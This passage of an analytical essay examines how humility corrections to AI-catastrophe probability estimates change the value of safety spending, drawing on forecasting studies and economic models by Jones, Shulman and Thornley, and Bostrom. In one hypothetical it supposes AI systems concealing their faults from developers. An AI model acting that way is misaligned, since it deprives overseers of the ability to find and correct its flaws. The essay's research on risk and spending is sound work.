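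The essay considers the objection that the person making the estimate may have reasoned badly, and answers that a well-supported pattern should stand until someone finds contrary evidence or a definite flaw. This is a sensible rule for deciding which theory to use, but it doesn't make the chance of an undiscovered flaw zero. The collider safety arguments also looked sound until physicists found problems with them.

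The reply is more persuasive when the claim is specific. A probability of one in a million may well be right for a detailed story about how AI destroys humanity, because every added detail makes the story less likely. But the catastrophe estimate covers every way AI could cause a permanent disaster. A thousand mutually exclusive scenarios, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance, would add up to 1%. A reader of the essay defended a low but non-zero estimate in this way, by adding up several specific dangers. An optimist can accept this and still arrive at a total of 0.01%, but he would have to defend that total, not just find each story far-fetched.

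### From political forecasts to AI catastrophe

Forecasters usually build their track records on questions that are settled fairly soon, so they can learn from their mistakes. According to The Atlantic, the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a four-year tournament, beginning in 2011, that included questions on whether Japan's Nikkei share index would close above 9,500 and whether a country would leave the European Union by a given date. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good early indicators of the long-run outcome are hard to find. People who estimate the chance of AI catastrophe may therefore be more overconfident than political forecasters.

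Participants in the 2022 tournament may also have thought harder about their answers. They had four months to exchange arguments, whereas forecasters in the long-range study spent only about a minute on each country. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the extra time did little to settle the participants' disagreement, even though they had incentives to share their best arguments.

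Extinction creates a further problem, because nobody would be left to score a forecast that came true. Any prediction of certain extinction that people can check must therefore have failed, however likely extinction was. So a long list of failed doomsday predictions doesn't by itself show how overconfident today's pessimists are, and a perfect record of predicting survival doesn't show that optimists forecast well.

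Forecasts of disasters that leave survivors can be scored, but a single event can change which group of forecasters scores better. In 1997, nuclear specialists in Tetlock's project put the probability that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, while the other forecasters put it at 18%. No such attack took place, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had occurred in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average penalty of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the other forecasters, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible.

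In some cases, the evidence favours more extreme estimates. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that if several advisers each arrive at 70% from different evidence, their combined estimate should be higher than 70%. Agreement among AI pessimists would strengthen their case in this way only if their reasons differed. If they all rely on the same few arguments, a single flaw could make them all wrong.

### Corrections with the same error weight

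The trivia results and Tetlock's study suggest an error weight of roughly 10–40%. They give no good reason to use different figures for optimists and pessimists. The range is only a rough guide for AI, since the original questions were much easier to check.

The fallback is harder to choose. Tetlock's study offered three possibilities for each question, so a third of them came true. Researchers may likewise write trivia statements so that half are true. We have no similar base rate for how often AI would cause a catastrophe if someone's reasoning about it were unsound. One option is to use other people's estimates, such as the tournament medians for extinction caused by AI by 2100, which were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

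| Error weight | Fallback | 99% becomes | 0.01% becomes | Optimist's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.38% | 89.1% | 0.05% | Rises 5-fold |
| 10% | 3% | 89.4% | 0.31% | Rises 31-fold |
| 40% | 0.38% | 59.6% | 0.16% | Rises 16-fold |
| 40% | 3% | 60.6% | 1.21% | Rises 121-fold |

The pessimist's expected loss falls by about 10% or about 40%, almost regardless of whose median she uses. The optimist's expected loss rises 5- to 121-fold, so the evidence supports a much less definite correction at the low end. Both fallback estimates leave out permanent disasters that people would survive, which is a reason to raise them, but the experiment with question formats gives some reason to suspect they are too high.

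In every row of the table, the optimist's correction is proportionally larger, but the pessimist's is at least 32 times as large in absolute terms. The pessimist's correction was only about nine times as large in the opening example because that example gave her a smaller error weight. With the AI experts' 3% as the fallback, the optimist needs an error weight of 33% to move from 0.01% to 1%. The same weight would move the pessimist from 99% to 67%, well below the 90% she reached in the example.

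## From expected loss to the value of safety spending

Raising the optimist's estimate from 0.01% to 1% makes his expected loss a hundred times as large, but no budget could prevent all of it. Safety spending is worth only the expected loss it prevents, which is ΔV if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by Δ. A programme that reduces a 1% risk to 0.99% prevents a hundredth of the expected loss.

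Spending is worth the whole expected loss only if it removes the whole risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate what society should pay to remove it. They compare a future in which AI has a 10% chance of causing immediate human extinction with one in which AI is certain to be safe, but people give up a fixed share of their consumption every year, forever. In one example, safe AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year, and society discounts future wellbeing by 3% a year. People would then be equally well off in the two futures if they gave up 87.5% of their consumption for safety.

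The same formula gives a price of almost 100% of consumption at both 99% and 90%, so the pessimist's correction makes no practical difference. The optimist's price rises about 90-fold, from 0.2% of consumption to 18.7%. Growiec and Prettner also report that an estimate as low as Yann LeCun's would justify paying at least 10% of consumption. But they represent his view as a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance 50 years later, which together are about 200 times the 0.01% that public lists attribute to him.

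Nobody can offer such a guarantee, so the value of real spending depends on its *tractability*, which is how much a given amount of money lowers the probability of catastrophe.

### Three ways spending could reduce the risk

Suppose a programme would close one specific route to disaster, such as the theft of a particular AI system, and everyone agrees that this would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. If V is the eight billion people now alive, the programme saves 80,000 lives in expectation. This calculation doesn't use anyone's estimate of the overall probability of catastrophe, so neither humility correction changes the result, even though the optimist's expected loss grows a hundredfold.

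This assumption can hold only for small reductions. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.01% can't believe that a programme would lower it by 0.1 percentage points. The pessimist may also doubt that closing one route lowers the risk even slightly, if she thinks several others lead to the same outcome.

A programme might instead remove a fixed fraction of the risk, such as 1%. Its value is then proportional to the expected loss, so the pessimist's correction multiplies that value by 0.91 and the optimist's multiplies it by 100, as in the opening example. Anyone who infers that safety spending is worth a hundred times more because the expected loss is a hundred times larger is assuming that the spending removes a fixed fraction of the risk.

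Finally, spending might lower the log-odds of catastrophe by a fixed amount. If p is the probability of catastrophe and L is its log-odds, then p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), and the slope of p with respect to L is p(1 − p). Lowering L by a small amount d therefore lowers p by about d × p(1 − p). This reduction is largest when p is 50% and approaches zero as p approaches 0% or 100%.

One reason to expect this pattern is that safety research may have to reach some unknown standard before it prevents catastrophe. If our uncertainty about how far the research is from that standard follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve similar to the normal distribution, each equal improvement in the research shifts the log-odds equally. Similarly, an extra hour of revising for an exam helps a student near the pass mark most and does little for one who is almost sure to pass or fail.

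For the pessimist, p(1 − p) rises from 0.0099 to 0.09, about ninefold. For the optimist, it rises from 0.0001 to 0.0099, about 99-fold. Both corrections therefore strengthen the case for spending, even though the pessimist's expected loss falls. The table below shows how many of the eight billion people a programme would save in expectation under each assumption.

| Effect of the programme | At 99% | At 90% | At 0.01% | At 1% |
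|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 0.001 percentage points | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Removes 1% of the risk | 79.2 million | 72 million | 8,000 | 800,000 |
| Lowers the log-odds by 0.01 | 0.8 million | 7.2 million | 8,000 | 0.8 million |

The pessimist's correction lowers the programme's value by 7.2 million lives if the programme removes a fixed fraction of the risk, but raises it by about 6.4 million if the programme shifts the log-odds. The optimist's correction adds about 0.8 million lives either way. If a government gave the two people equal weight, the two corrections together would therefore lower the programme's value under the fixed-fraction assumption and raise it under the log-odds one.

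Real safety work may fit none of these patterns exactly. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and developing stronger models. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the monthly chance of losing control of AI. In one simulation, moving some computing power from customers to safety cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. With the same limit on how much customers can lose, safety work cuts a starting probability of 25% to 14%.

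These are reductions of 24 and 11 percentage points, or 32% and 44% of the risk. The effort divides the odds by about 2.9 in the first case and 2.0 in the second, so the log-odds don't shift by a fixed amount either. But both of Gan's results correspond to cutting the total hazard H, the monthly danger added up over the whole period, by nearly the same proportion, a little under half. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

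Halving the hazard would lower the pessimist's estimate by 9 percentage points, from 99% to 90%. If humility had already brought her estimate down to 90%, the same halving would lower it by 22 points, to 68%. Her correction would therefore make the same effort worth about 2.4 times as much. The optimist's correction would again make it worth about a hundred times as much. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario built from judgements about risk, so they illustrate how safety research could work but don't measure how well it does.

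The optimist's correction therefore multiplies the value of safety spending by close to 100, unless the spending lowers risk by a fixed number of percentage points. The effect of the pessimist's correction is much less certain, ranging from a slight fall in that value to a ninefold rise.

### When tractability depends on who is right

So far, the value of spending has depended only on a person's overall estimate. But someone who thinks the original argument might be flawed has to consider both the case where it is sound and the case where it isn't. The same spending may work much better in one case than in the other.

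Suppose the optimist expects AI to stay safe because developers can find and correct faults as they appear. If he is right, more spending on this work might remove 10% of the small risk that remains. If he is wrong, perhaps because AI systems conceal their faults, the same spending might remove only 1% of a much larger risk.

Before the correction, spending removes 10% of a 0.01% risk, or 0.001 percentage points. The correction adds a 10% chance that he is wrong, in which case the risk is the fallback of 10% and spending removes only 1% of it. Spending then removes (0.9 × 0.01% × 10%) + (0.1 × 10% × 1%), or 0.0109 percentage points. The value of spending rises about elevenfold, although his catastrophe estimate rises 101-fold.

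If r is the fraction of the risk that spending removes when the reasoning is sound, and r′ the fraction when it is unsound, the general multiplier is

(1 − ε) + (εq/p)(r′/r)

With these values of ε and q, the optimist's correction would lower the value of spending only if r′ were less than a thousandth of r. We can therefore be fairly confident that the correction raises the value of spending, but the size of the increase depends on r′/r, which nobody has measured.

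The ratio could also be greater than one. An optimist might think the only remaining danger is a freak accident that research could do little to prevent. If spending would remove 1% of that danger, but 10% of the risk in a world where the optimist's reasoning was wrong, the correction would make the spending about a thousand times as valuable.

A pessimist who thinks controlling advanced AI is almost impossible would expect safety spending to work better if she is wrong. Suppose it would remove 0.1% of the risk if she is right and 10% if she isn't. At her estimate of 99%, the spending removes 0.099 percentage points of risk. After a correction with the same error weight and fallback, it removes 0.189 points, nearly twice as much. Her expected loss has fallen by 9%, but she has more reason to spend because she now gives some weight to a possibility in which the money would help.

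The ninefold rise under the log-odds assumption depends on the same distinction. If the pessimist decides that she exaggerated her evidence, she may adopt 90% as her single estimate of the risk. A small log-odds shift is then worth nine times as much as before. But if she allows that her argument may be flawed, she gives 90% weight to a risk of 99% and 10% weight to a risk of 10%. Spending acts on one of those two risks, not on their average, so p(1 − p) has to be calculated for each and then weighted. The result is 0.0179, only 1.8 times the original 0.0099.

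The corresponding figure for the optimist is 91-fold, close to 99-fold. So the value of spending depends a good deal on which kind of mistake the pessimist admits to, even though her estimate ends up at about 90% either way.

### Jones's model of optimal spending

The value of one programme doesn't settle how large the whole budget should be, because each further dollar usually achieves less than the last, and it takes money from other things people want. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) includes both effects in an economic model.

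Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the value that US agencies put on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US GDP per person. He also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during Covid-19 in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount. His main results place no value on future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on catastrophic risks, even without appealing to the distant future.

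In the model, society faces one dangerous period of T years, and at the end of it everyone either dies or survives. During the period, society spends a share s of its income on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of extinction is

δ(s) = δ₀[(1 − φ) + φe^(−as)]

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, which corresponds to the catastrophe estimate p, and φ is the part of that risk that unlimited spending could remove. The number a measures how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones calculates it from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on the problem, so that a = −T ln(1 − ξ).

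| | Baseline | Range in the main simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove, φ | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP, ξ | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a remaining life | $10 million, or 180 years of consumption | $5–15 million |
| Length of the dangerous period, T | 10 years | 5–20 years |

Under the baseline Jones describes in slides from August 2025, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He also discounts the future by about 1% a year and sets relative risk aversion at 2, so an extra dollar matters four times as much to people whose consumption has halved.

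Society should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would have done as consumption. This gives the condition

e^(as) = aφδ₀W(1 − s)²

where W is the value of a remaining life, in years of consumption, when the danger arrives. Three steps turn it into numbers.

1. A period of 10 years and a ξ of 50% give a = 10 × ln 2, or 6.93.
2. An average American of 40 has about 40 years left to live, worth 180 years of consumption. Ten years later there are 30 left, worth 135, and discounting reduces this to about 122, so W = 122.
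3. Multiplying 6.93 by a φ of 0.5 and by 122 gives about 423.

The condition becomes e^(6.93s) = 423δ₀(1 − s)². At a risk of 1%, both sides equal about 3.0 when s is 15.8%, so society should spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years. Jones finds that the optimum falls to 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 0.5% and rises to 23.2% at a risk of 2%.

If the right-hand side is below 1 when s is zero, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. This happens when δ₀ is below 1/423, or about 0.24%. At a risk of 0.1%, for example, Jones says society should spend nothing. Spending nothing is also optimal at a risk of 1% if either φ or ξ is a fifth of its baseline value, so doubts about tractability can offset a large increase in the catastrophe estimate.

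More effective spending can lower the optimal budget. Raising ξ from 50% to 80% lowers the optimum from 15.8% to 12.5% of GDP, because society can remove most of the removable risk for less money. Counting as many future people as are alive today raises the optimum to 29.5%. Jones values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today, because they have all their years ahead of them, so including them triples the value at stake.

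### The running example in the model

Jones's main simulations stop at a risk of 2% and another set stops at 10%, so applying his equation to 90% and 99% extrapolates well beyond the range he considered. The table keeps all his other baseline values and includes the smallest and largest corrections that the four rules for equal humility gave the optimist.

| Catastrophe estimate | 423δ₀ | Optimal spending, share of GDP |
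|---|---|---|
| 99% | 419 | 60.4% |
| 90% | 381 | 59.6% |
| 9.01% | 38.1 | 38.5% |
| 1% | 4.23 | 15.8% |
| 0.11% | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.04 | 0 |

At 99%, for example, both sides of the condition equal about 66 when s is 60.4%, since e^(6.93 × 0.604) is 65.8 and 419 × 0.396² is 65.7.

The pessimist's correction lowers her optimal budget by less than one percentage point of GDP. Spending 60% of GDP already removes almost all the risk that spending can remove. Because φ is 50%, she still faces a risk of about 50%, and further cuts in consumption would hurt more than they helped. Even a much larger correction, to a risk estimate of 60%, would leave her optimal budget at 56% of GDP. That correction would require an error weight of about 40%.

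The optimist's budget goes from nothing to 15.8% of GDP if he raises his risk estimate to 1%, but stays at nothing if he raises it only to 0.11%. Because the model assumes that spending removes a fixed fraction of the risk, the first dollar becomes a hundred times as valuable in the first case and eleven times as valuable in the second. It isn't worth spending until it becomes about 24 times as valuable. An elevenfold rise is therefore too small, whether it comes from a modest correction to 0.11% or from a larger one combined with lower tractability, as in the earlier example.

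Just above the threshold, the optimal budget rises steeply, from zero to 1% of GDP as the risk goes from 0.24% to 0.26%. In the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026). No one can claim to estimate such a risk to anywhere near two hundredths of a percentage point.

The optimist's budget therefore depends heavily on the choice of fallback probability. If he uses the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, he should spend nothing, whether the error weight is 10% or 40%. If he uses the AI experts' 3%, he should spend 3.0% of GDP with a 10% error weight and 17.8% with a 40% error weight.

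Jones told Gilson that a 1% chance of disaster is enough to justify large measures, and that people don't need to believe the chance is 90% before they act. In his model, a risk 90 times as high justifies less than four times the budget.

However, the baseline result at 1% is hard to accept as it stands. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and, in the model, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If a remaining life is worth 122 years of consumption, removing a third of a percentage point of risk is worth only about 0.41 years. GDP equals consumption in the model when nobody spends on safety, so the cost is nearly four times the benefit.

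The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The equation expresses the value of life in years of consumption but income and spending in ten-year periods. Using the same unit for both divides 423 by ten, so each budget corresponds to a risk ten times as high.

| Catastrophe estimate | Jones's equation | With consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.4% of GDP | 39.4% of GDP |
| 90% | 59.6% | 38.5% |
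| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0 | 0 |

With consistent units, spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The pessimist's correction still makes little difference, but the optimist should now spend nothing even after raising his estimate a hundredfold to 1%. To justify spending at that risk, he would need to count more than the lives of people now alive, or expect the money to reduce risk more effectively than Jones assumes. Jones's allowance for future generations would be enough, since tripling the value at stake raises optimal spending at a 1% risk to about 2.7% of GDP.

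### How well the spending would work

Jones acknowledges great uncertainty about his parameters and ran 10 million simulations, drawing values at random from the ranges in his table. On average, the optimal budget was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. In 33.1% it was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he raised the maximum risk from 2% to 10%, the average budget rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%. These results use the original units, so consistent units would lower the average budgets and raise the share of runs with no spending.

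The best budget for someone who is uncertain also differs from the average of the optimal budgets. Each run finds the right amount for a society that knows the risk and how well spending works, but a real government has to choose before it knows either. Suppose the optimist gives 90% weight to a risk of 0.01% and 10% weight to a risk of 10%. In Jones's equation, the best budgets for those two risks are zero and 39.5% of GDP, which average about 4%. But his overall risk estimate is 1.01%, for which the best budget is 15.9% of GDP.

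The parameters for effectiveness have the weakest support. In a simpler calculation, Jones supposes that spending 1% more would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level, and arrives at a budget of at least 1.8% of GDP. He calls the 0.01% figure plausible but cites no data for it. The economist Danial Lashkari questions it in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* and asks what the investment would consist of. Jones's full model makes a much stronger assumption, with 1% more spending lowering the risk by 0.275% at the optimum.

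Lashkari also doubts that society can choose safety spending separately from the pace of AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *i think we will be ok*, arguing that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI's improvement dramatically. If he is right, society would mainly give up benefits of AI in exchange for safety, and Jones's budget doesn't include that loss.

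Asteroid defence, a technology that people understand better, offers a comparison. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion to lower the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by 1.2 in 100,000. For a population of 340 million, this implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life at the end of his ten-year period. With consistent units in Jones's model, the lower value would raise the risk at which spending starts from 2.4% to about 24%.

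Chevalier doesn't conclude that lives are worth so little, because the public may find small probabilities hard to judge and each country has a reason to let others pay for protection that benefits everyone. She accepts that Jones's figures may describe what governments ought to spend if extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. But free-riding also limits what one country's spending can achieve, because another country may respond to safer American AI by taking more risks with its own.

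Jones (2026) has since suggested a smaller sum in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, where he calls it easy to justify spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of US GDP. If 340 million American lives are valued at $10 million each, a 1% risk means an expected loss of $34 trillion, so a single payment of $100 billion would have to remove about 0.3% of the risk to be worthwhile. Under his baseline assumptions about effectiveness, it would remove about 0.1%. At that effectiveness, the payment would be worthwhile only if the risk were about 2.6% or more. At a 1% risk, the money would have to be about three times as effective. At the optimist's original 0.01%, it would have to remove 29% of the risk.

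Actual spending is much lower. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times article, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. At that scale, the average effect of spending hundreds of billions of dollars may be a poor guide to what more money would achieve, because funders can choose the most promising projects first. For the optimist who puts the risk at 0.01%, a further $100 million would be worthwhile if it removed about 0.03% of that risk. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, it would be worthwhile if it removed about 0.0003%.

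## Which decisions the corrections can change

A humility correction can multiply the expected value of a safety programme without changing whether anyone should fund it. One programme may cost so much that it isn't worth funding even after its expected value rises a hundredfold, and another may already be worth funding without the correction. Similarly, someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 30% will take one whether the forecast is 80% or 95%.

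The *decision threshold* of a measure is its cost divided by the loss it would prevent if catastrophe were otherwise certain. If a measure costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk, it prevents an expected loss of rpV, so it is worth its cost when p is above

t = C/(rV)

A correction changes the decision only if it moves the risk estimate p across the threshold t. A measure that lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points has no such threshold, because its value doesn't depend on p.

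Suppose V is 340 million American lives at $10 million each, and a programme would remove 1% of the risk. The programme would be worth $34 trillion if catastrophe were otherwise certain, so the pessimist should pay up to $33.7 trillion for it at 99% and up to $30.6 trillion at 90%. Her correction changes her decision only if the price falls between those two figures, both roughly a year's US GDP. The most the optimist should pay rises from $3.4 billion to $340 billion, and many programmes a government might consider have prices in that range.

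The optimist's correction is more likely than the pessimist's to affect whether a government funds affordable safety measures, because the thresholds for those measures are mostly far below 90%. If thresholds were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the pessimist's correction would change about nine times as many decisions, since her range is about nine times as wide in dollars.

### Thresholds in government cost-benefit analysis

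US agencies decide which safety rules are worth their cost by putting a value on small reductions in the risk of death. They ask people how much they would pay for such a reduction, or look at how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $11.8 million to save one life on average. The Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

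In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to a ten-year US package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Even if the government values a life at only $7 million and discounts future benefits by 7% a year, that reduction is worth at least $646 billion to the United States.

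On those cautious figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the probability by about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85%, so a reduction of 0.1 points would remove about 5% of it. If the package always removed that fraction, it would break even at a total risk of about 1.1%. They consider a reduction of 0.5 points more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, that threshold falls to about 0.09%.

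AI safety research and governance make up at most $10 billion of the package. Shulman and Thornley don't separately estimate how much this part would reduce the risk, so its threshold depends on the reduction one assumes. The table uses their cautious value of life and discount rate, but includes the deaths of all 330 million Americans because the catastrophe here is extinction.

| Share of AI risk that $10 billion removes | Decision threshold | Optimist at 0.01% | Optimist at 1% |
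|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.009% | Fund | Fund |
| 1% | 0.09% | Don't fund | Fund |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | Don't fund | Fund |
| 0.01% | 8.5% | Don't fund | Don't fund |

The optimist's correction changes the decision in the two middle rows. A smaller correction, to 0.11%, would change it only if the $10 billion removed 1% of the risk. The pessimist should fund the research in every row, before and after her correction. Her decision would change only if the money removed about 0.0009% of the risk.

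These thresholds apply to the risk over the coming decade. If the optimist's 0.01% covers a century and the risk is spread evenly, his estimate for the decade is about 0.001%. A hundredfold correction would raise that to 0.1%, just enough to justify the spending if it removes 1% of the risk.

The threshold also depends on whose lives the government counts. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost. Including future generations can lower thresholds so far that neither humility correction changes the decision. If V were a thousand times as large, the threshold in the table's second row would be about 0.00009%, and the optimist should fund the research even at his original estimate of 0.01%.

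Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to reason this way, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject those sacrifices. To justify many of the measures they recommend, governments only need to know that the risk exceeds some low value.

### Giving up or delaying advanced AI

Unlike research, a ban takes away the benefits of AI, so the decision threshold for a ban can be much higher. Jones calculates this threshold in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal in 2024.

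In his model, society chooses once whether to adopt advanced AI. If it does, AI kills everyone immediately with probability δ. If AI turns out to be safe, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. AI may also halve the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. If U₀ is the value of a future without AI and U₁ the value of a future with safe AI, society should adopt AI when (1 − δ)U₁ is greater than U₀. The highest acceptable risk is

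δ* = (U₁ − U₀)/U₁

This ratio is also the decision threshold for giving up AI. The numerator is the benefit people would lose without AI, and the denominator is everything a catastrophe would destroy.

The result depends heavily on risk aversion, which in this model determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When risk aversion is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. On Jones's figures, wellbeing then cannot exceed 7 units a year, and the average American already has 6.

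At a risk aversion of 2, the future is worth 325 units without AI and 341.7 units with safe AI that only speeds up growth. Giving up AI would lose 16.7 of those 341.7 units, so the acceptable risk is 4.9%. If AI also halves mortality, the future with AI is worth 458 units and the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Jones also calculates the cutoffs for an extreme "singularity" case, in which safe AI immediately makes consumption unlimited.

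| Risk aversion | Faster growth | Faster growth and half the mortality | Singularity | Singularity and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In his slides for the talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) summarises the acceptable risk for faster growth as 33% with logarithmic utility and "2% or less" with a risk aversion of 2 or 3. The 2% figure fits a risk aversion of 3, but his own calculation gives 4.9% for a risk aversion of 2. If AI also halves mortality, he puts the acceptable risk at about 25%.

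The 33% matches the result of a simpler version of the model, in which society decides how long to use AI and each year of use carries the same risk. With logarithmic utility and a 1% annual risk, society should use AI for 40 years. Consumption would then grow 55-fold, at a total extinction risk of 33%. If the annual risk is 2%, society should stop at once. The decision changes at an annual risk of about 1.7%, so raising an estimate from 1% to 2% would change it from 40 years of use to stopping at once, but raising the estimate further, even to 90%, would have no effect.

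Suppose someone puts the one-time risk at 40%, has a risk aversion of 2 and expects safe AI to halve mortality. The risk exceeds the 29% cutoff, so society should give up AI. If they lower their estimate to 20% out of humility, society should go ahead. The same correction also reverses the decision if utility is near-logarithmic and AI only speeds up growth, because the cutoff is then 35%. If risk aversion is 2 and AI doesn't reduce mortality, both estimates are far above the 4.9% cutoff, so the correction doesn't change the decision.

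Halving an estimate of 40% is a large correction. An error weight of 10% with a 10% fallback would lower it only to 37%, still above all three cutoffs. But an error weight of 40%, the upper end of the range suggested by the forecasting evidence, would lower it to about 25% with a fallback of 3%, the AI experts' median. That would reverse the decision at the 29% and 35% cutoffs. Geoffrey Hinton's move from more than 50% to 10–20% would also reverse it at those cutoffs. Humility can therefore count against an expensive safety measure, even for someone who still thinks the risk is high.

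The optimist's correction does not change this choice, because his new estimate of 1% is a hundred times the old one but still below every cutoff in the table. He would have reason to give up AI in any of these cases only if his estimate rose much further, for example to the 9.01% that the nine-percentage-point rule gives.

When the pessimist lowers their risk estimate from 99% to 90%, it crosses only the two cutoffs for near-logarithmic utility and a singularity. In those cases, a future without AI would be worth less than a tenth as much as one with safe AI. With exactly logarithmic utility, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers higher risk aversion.

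Longer lives can also justify accepting a very high risk. When Jones gives the future more weight and assumes that AI brings a singularity and halves mortality, the cutoff for acceptable risk is about 91% at a risk aversion of 2 or 3. It is this high because future generations would live longer too. If mortality stays the same, giving the future more weight instead lowers the acceptable risk towards zero.

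Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence raises average life expectancy if the risk is below 97%. That threshold depends on survivors living more than 30 times as long as they otherwise would.

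By that standard, the correction would reverse the pessimist's decision, because she should oppose a launch at 99% and support one at 90%. Bostrom doesn't claim that a 97% risk is acceptable, and his more complicated models include factors such as the diminishing value of extra years. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also warns that the analysis leaves out the impersonal goal of minimising existential risk. Someone who cares about whether humanity has a future would set a much lower cutoff.

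Few proposals involve giving up AI forever, and a temporary pause sacrifices far less value. In Jones's model, with a risk aversion of 2 and halved mortality, waiting a year lowers the value of a future with safe AI from 458 to 455 units. If safety work during that year removed a tenth of the risk, the pause would be worthwhile at any risk above about 5.5%. Someone who corrects their estimate from 40% to 20% should support this pause at either figure, although the correction reverses their decision on giving up AI altogether. The optimist should oppose the pause at both 0.01% and 1%, because even if it removed half the risk, it would be worthwhile only above about 1.3%.

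The cutoffs are uncertain too. *The Economics of p(doom)* treats risk aversion between 0.7 and 2 as comfortably covering the reasonable estimates. If AI speeds up growth without lowering mortality, the cutoff falls from 35% to 4.9% as risk aversion rises from 1.01 to 2. The paper urges caution about the results because economists have rarely applied these utility functions to extinction. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that none of his results are predictive or prescriptive. Someone whose risk estimate is 40% and who wants to know whether to give up AI may learn more by examining their attitude to risk than by adjusting the estimate.

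### When a panel pools its estimates

A government or funder usually has to combine, or *pool*, estimates from several people. Suppose it consults five people whose estimates are 0.01%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 99%. It could average the probabilities, or average the log-odds and convert the result back into a probability.

| | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 32.0% | 9.3% |
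| Only the lowest corrected, to 1% | 32.2% | 20.4% |
| Only the highest corrected, to 90% | 30.2% | 5.9% |
| Both corrected | 30.4% | 13.7% |

When the panel averages probabilities, each correction moves the average by a fifth of the correction's size in percentage points. The high-end correction therefore has about nine times the effect of the low-end one, and together they lower the panel's expected loss by 5%.

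When the panel averages log-odds, the low-end correction has the larger effect because it is larger on that scale, and the two corrections together raise the pooled estimate by nearly half. If the optimist's correction were the same size in log-odds as the high-end correction, going from 0.01% to 0.11%, the two would cancel out and the pooled estimate would stay at 9.3%.

If everyone on the panel instead makes an equal allowance for flawed reasoning, the average moves towards the fallback just as a single estimate would. With an error weight of 10% and a fallback of 10%, the average falls from 32.0% to 29.8%. With an error weight of 40% and a fallback of 3%, it falls from 32.0% to 20.4%. Asking everyone to be humbler therefore lowers the panel's expected loss whenever its average is above the fallback.

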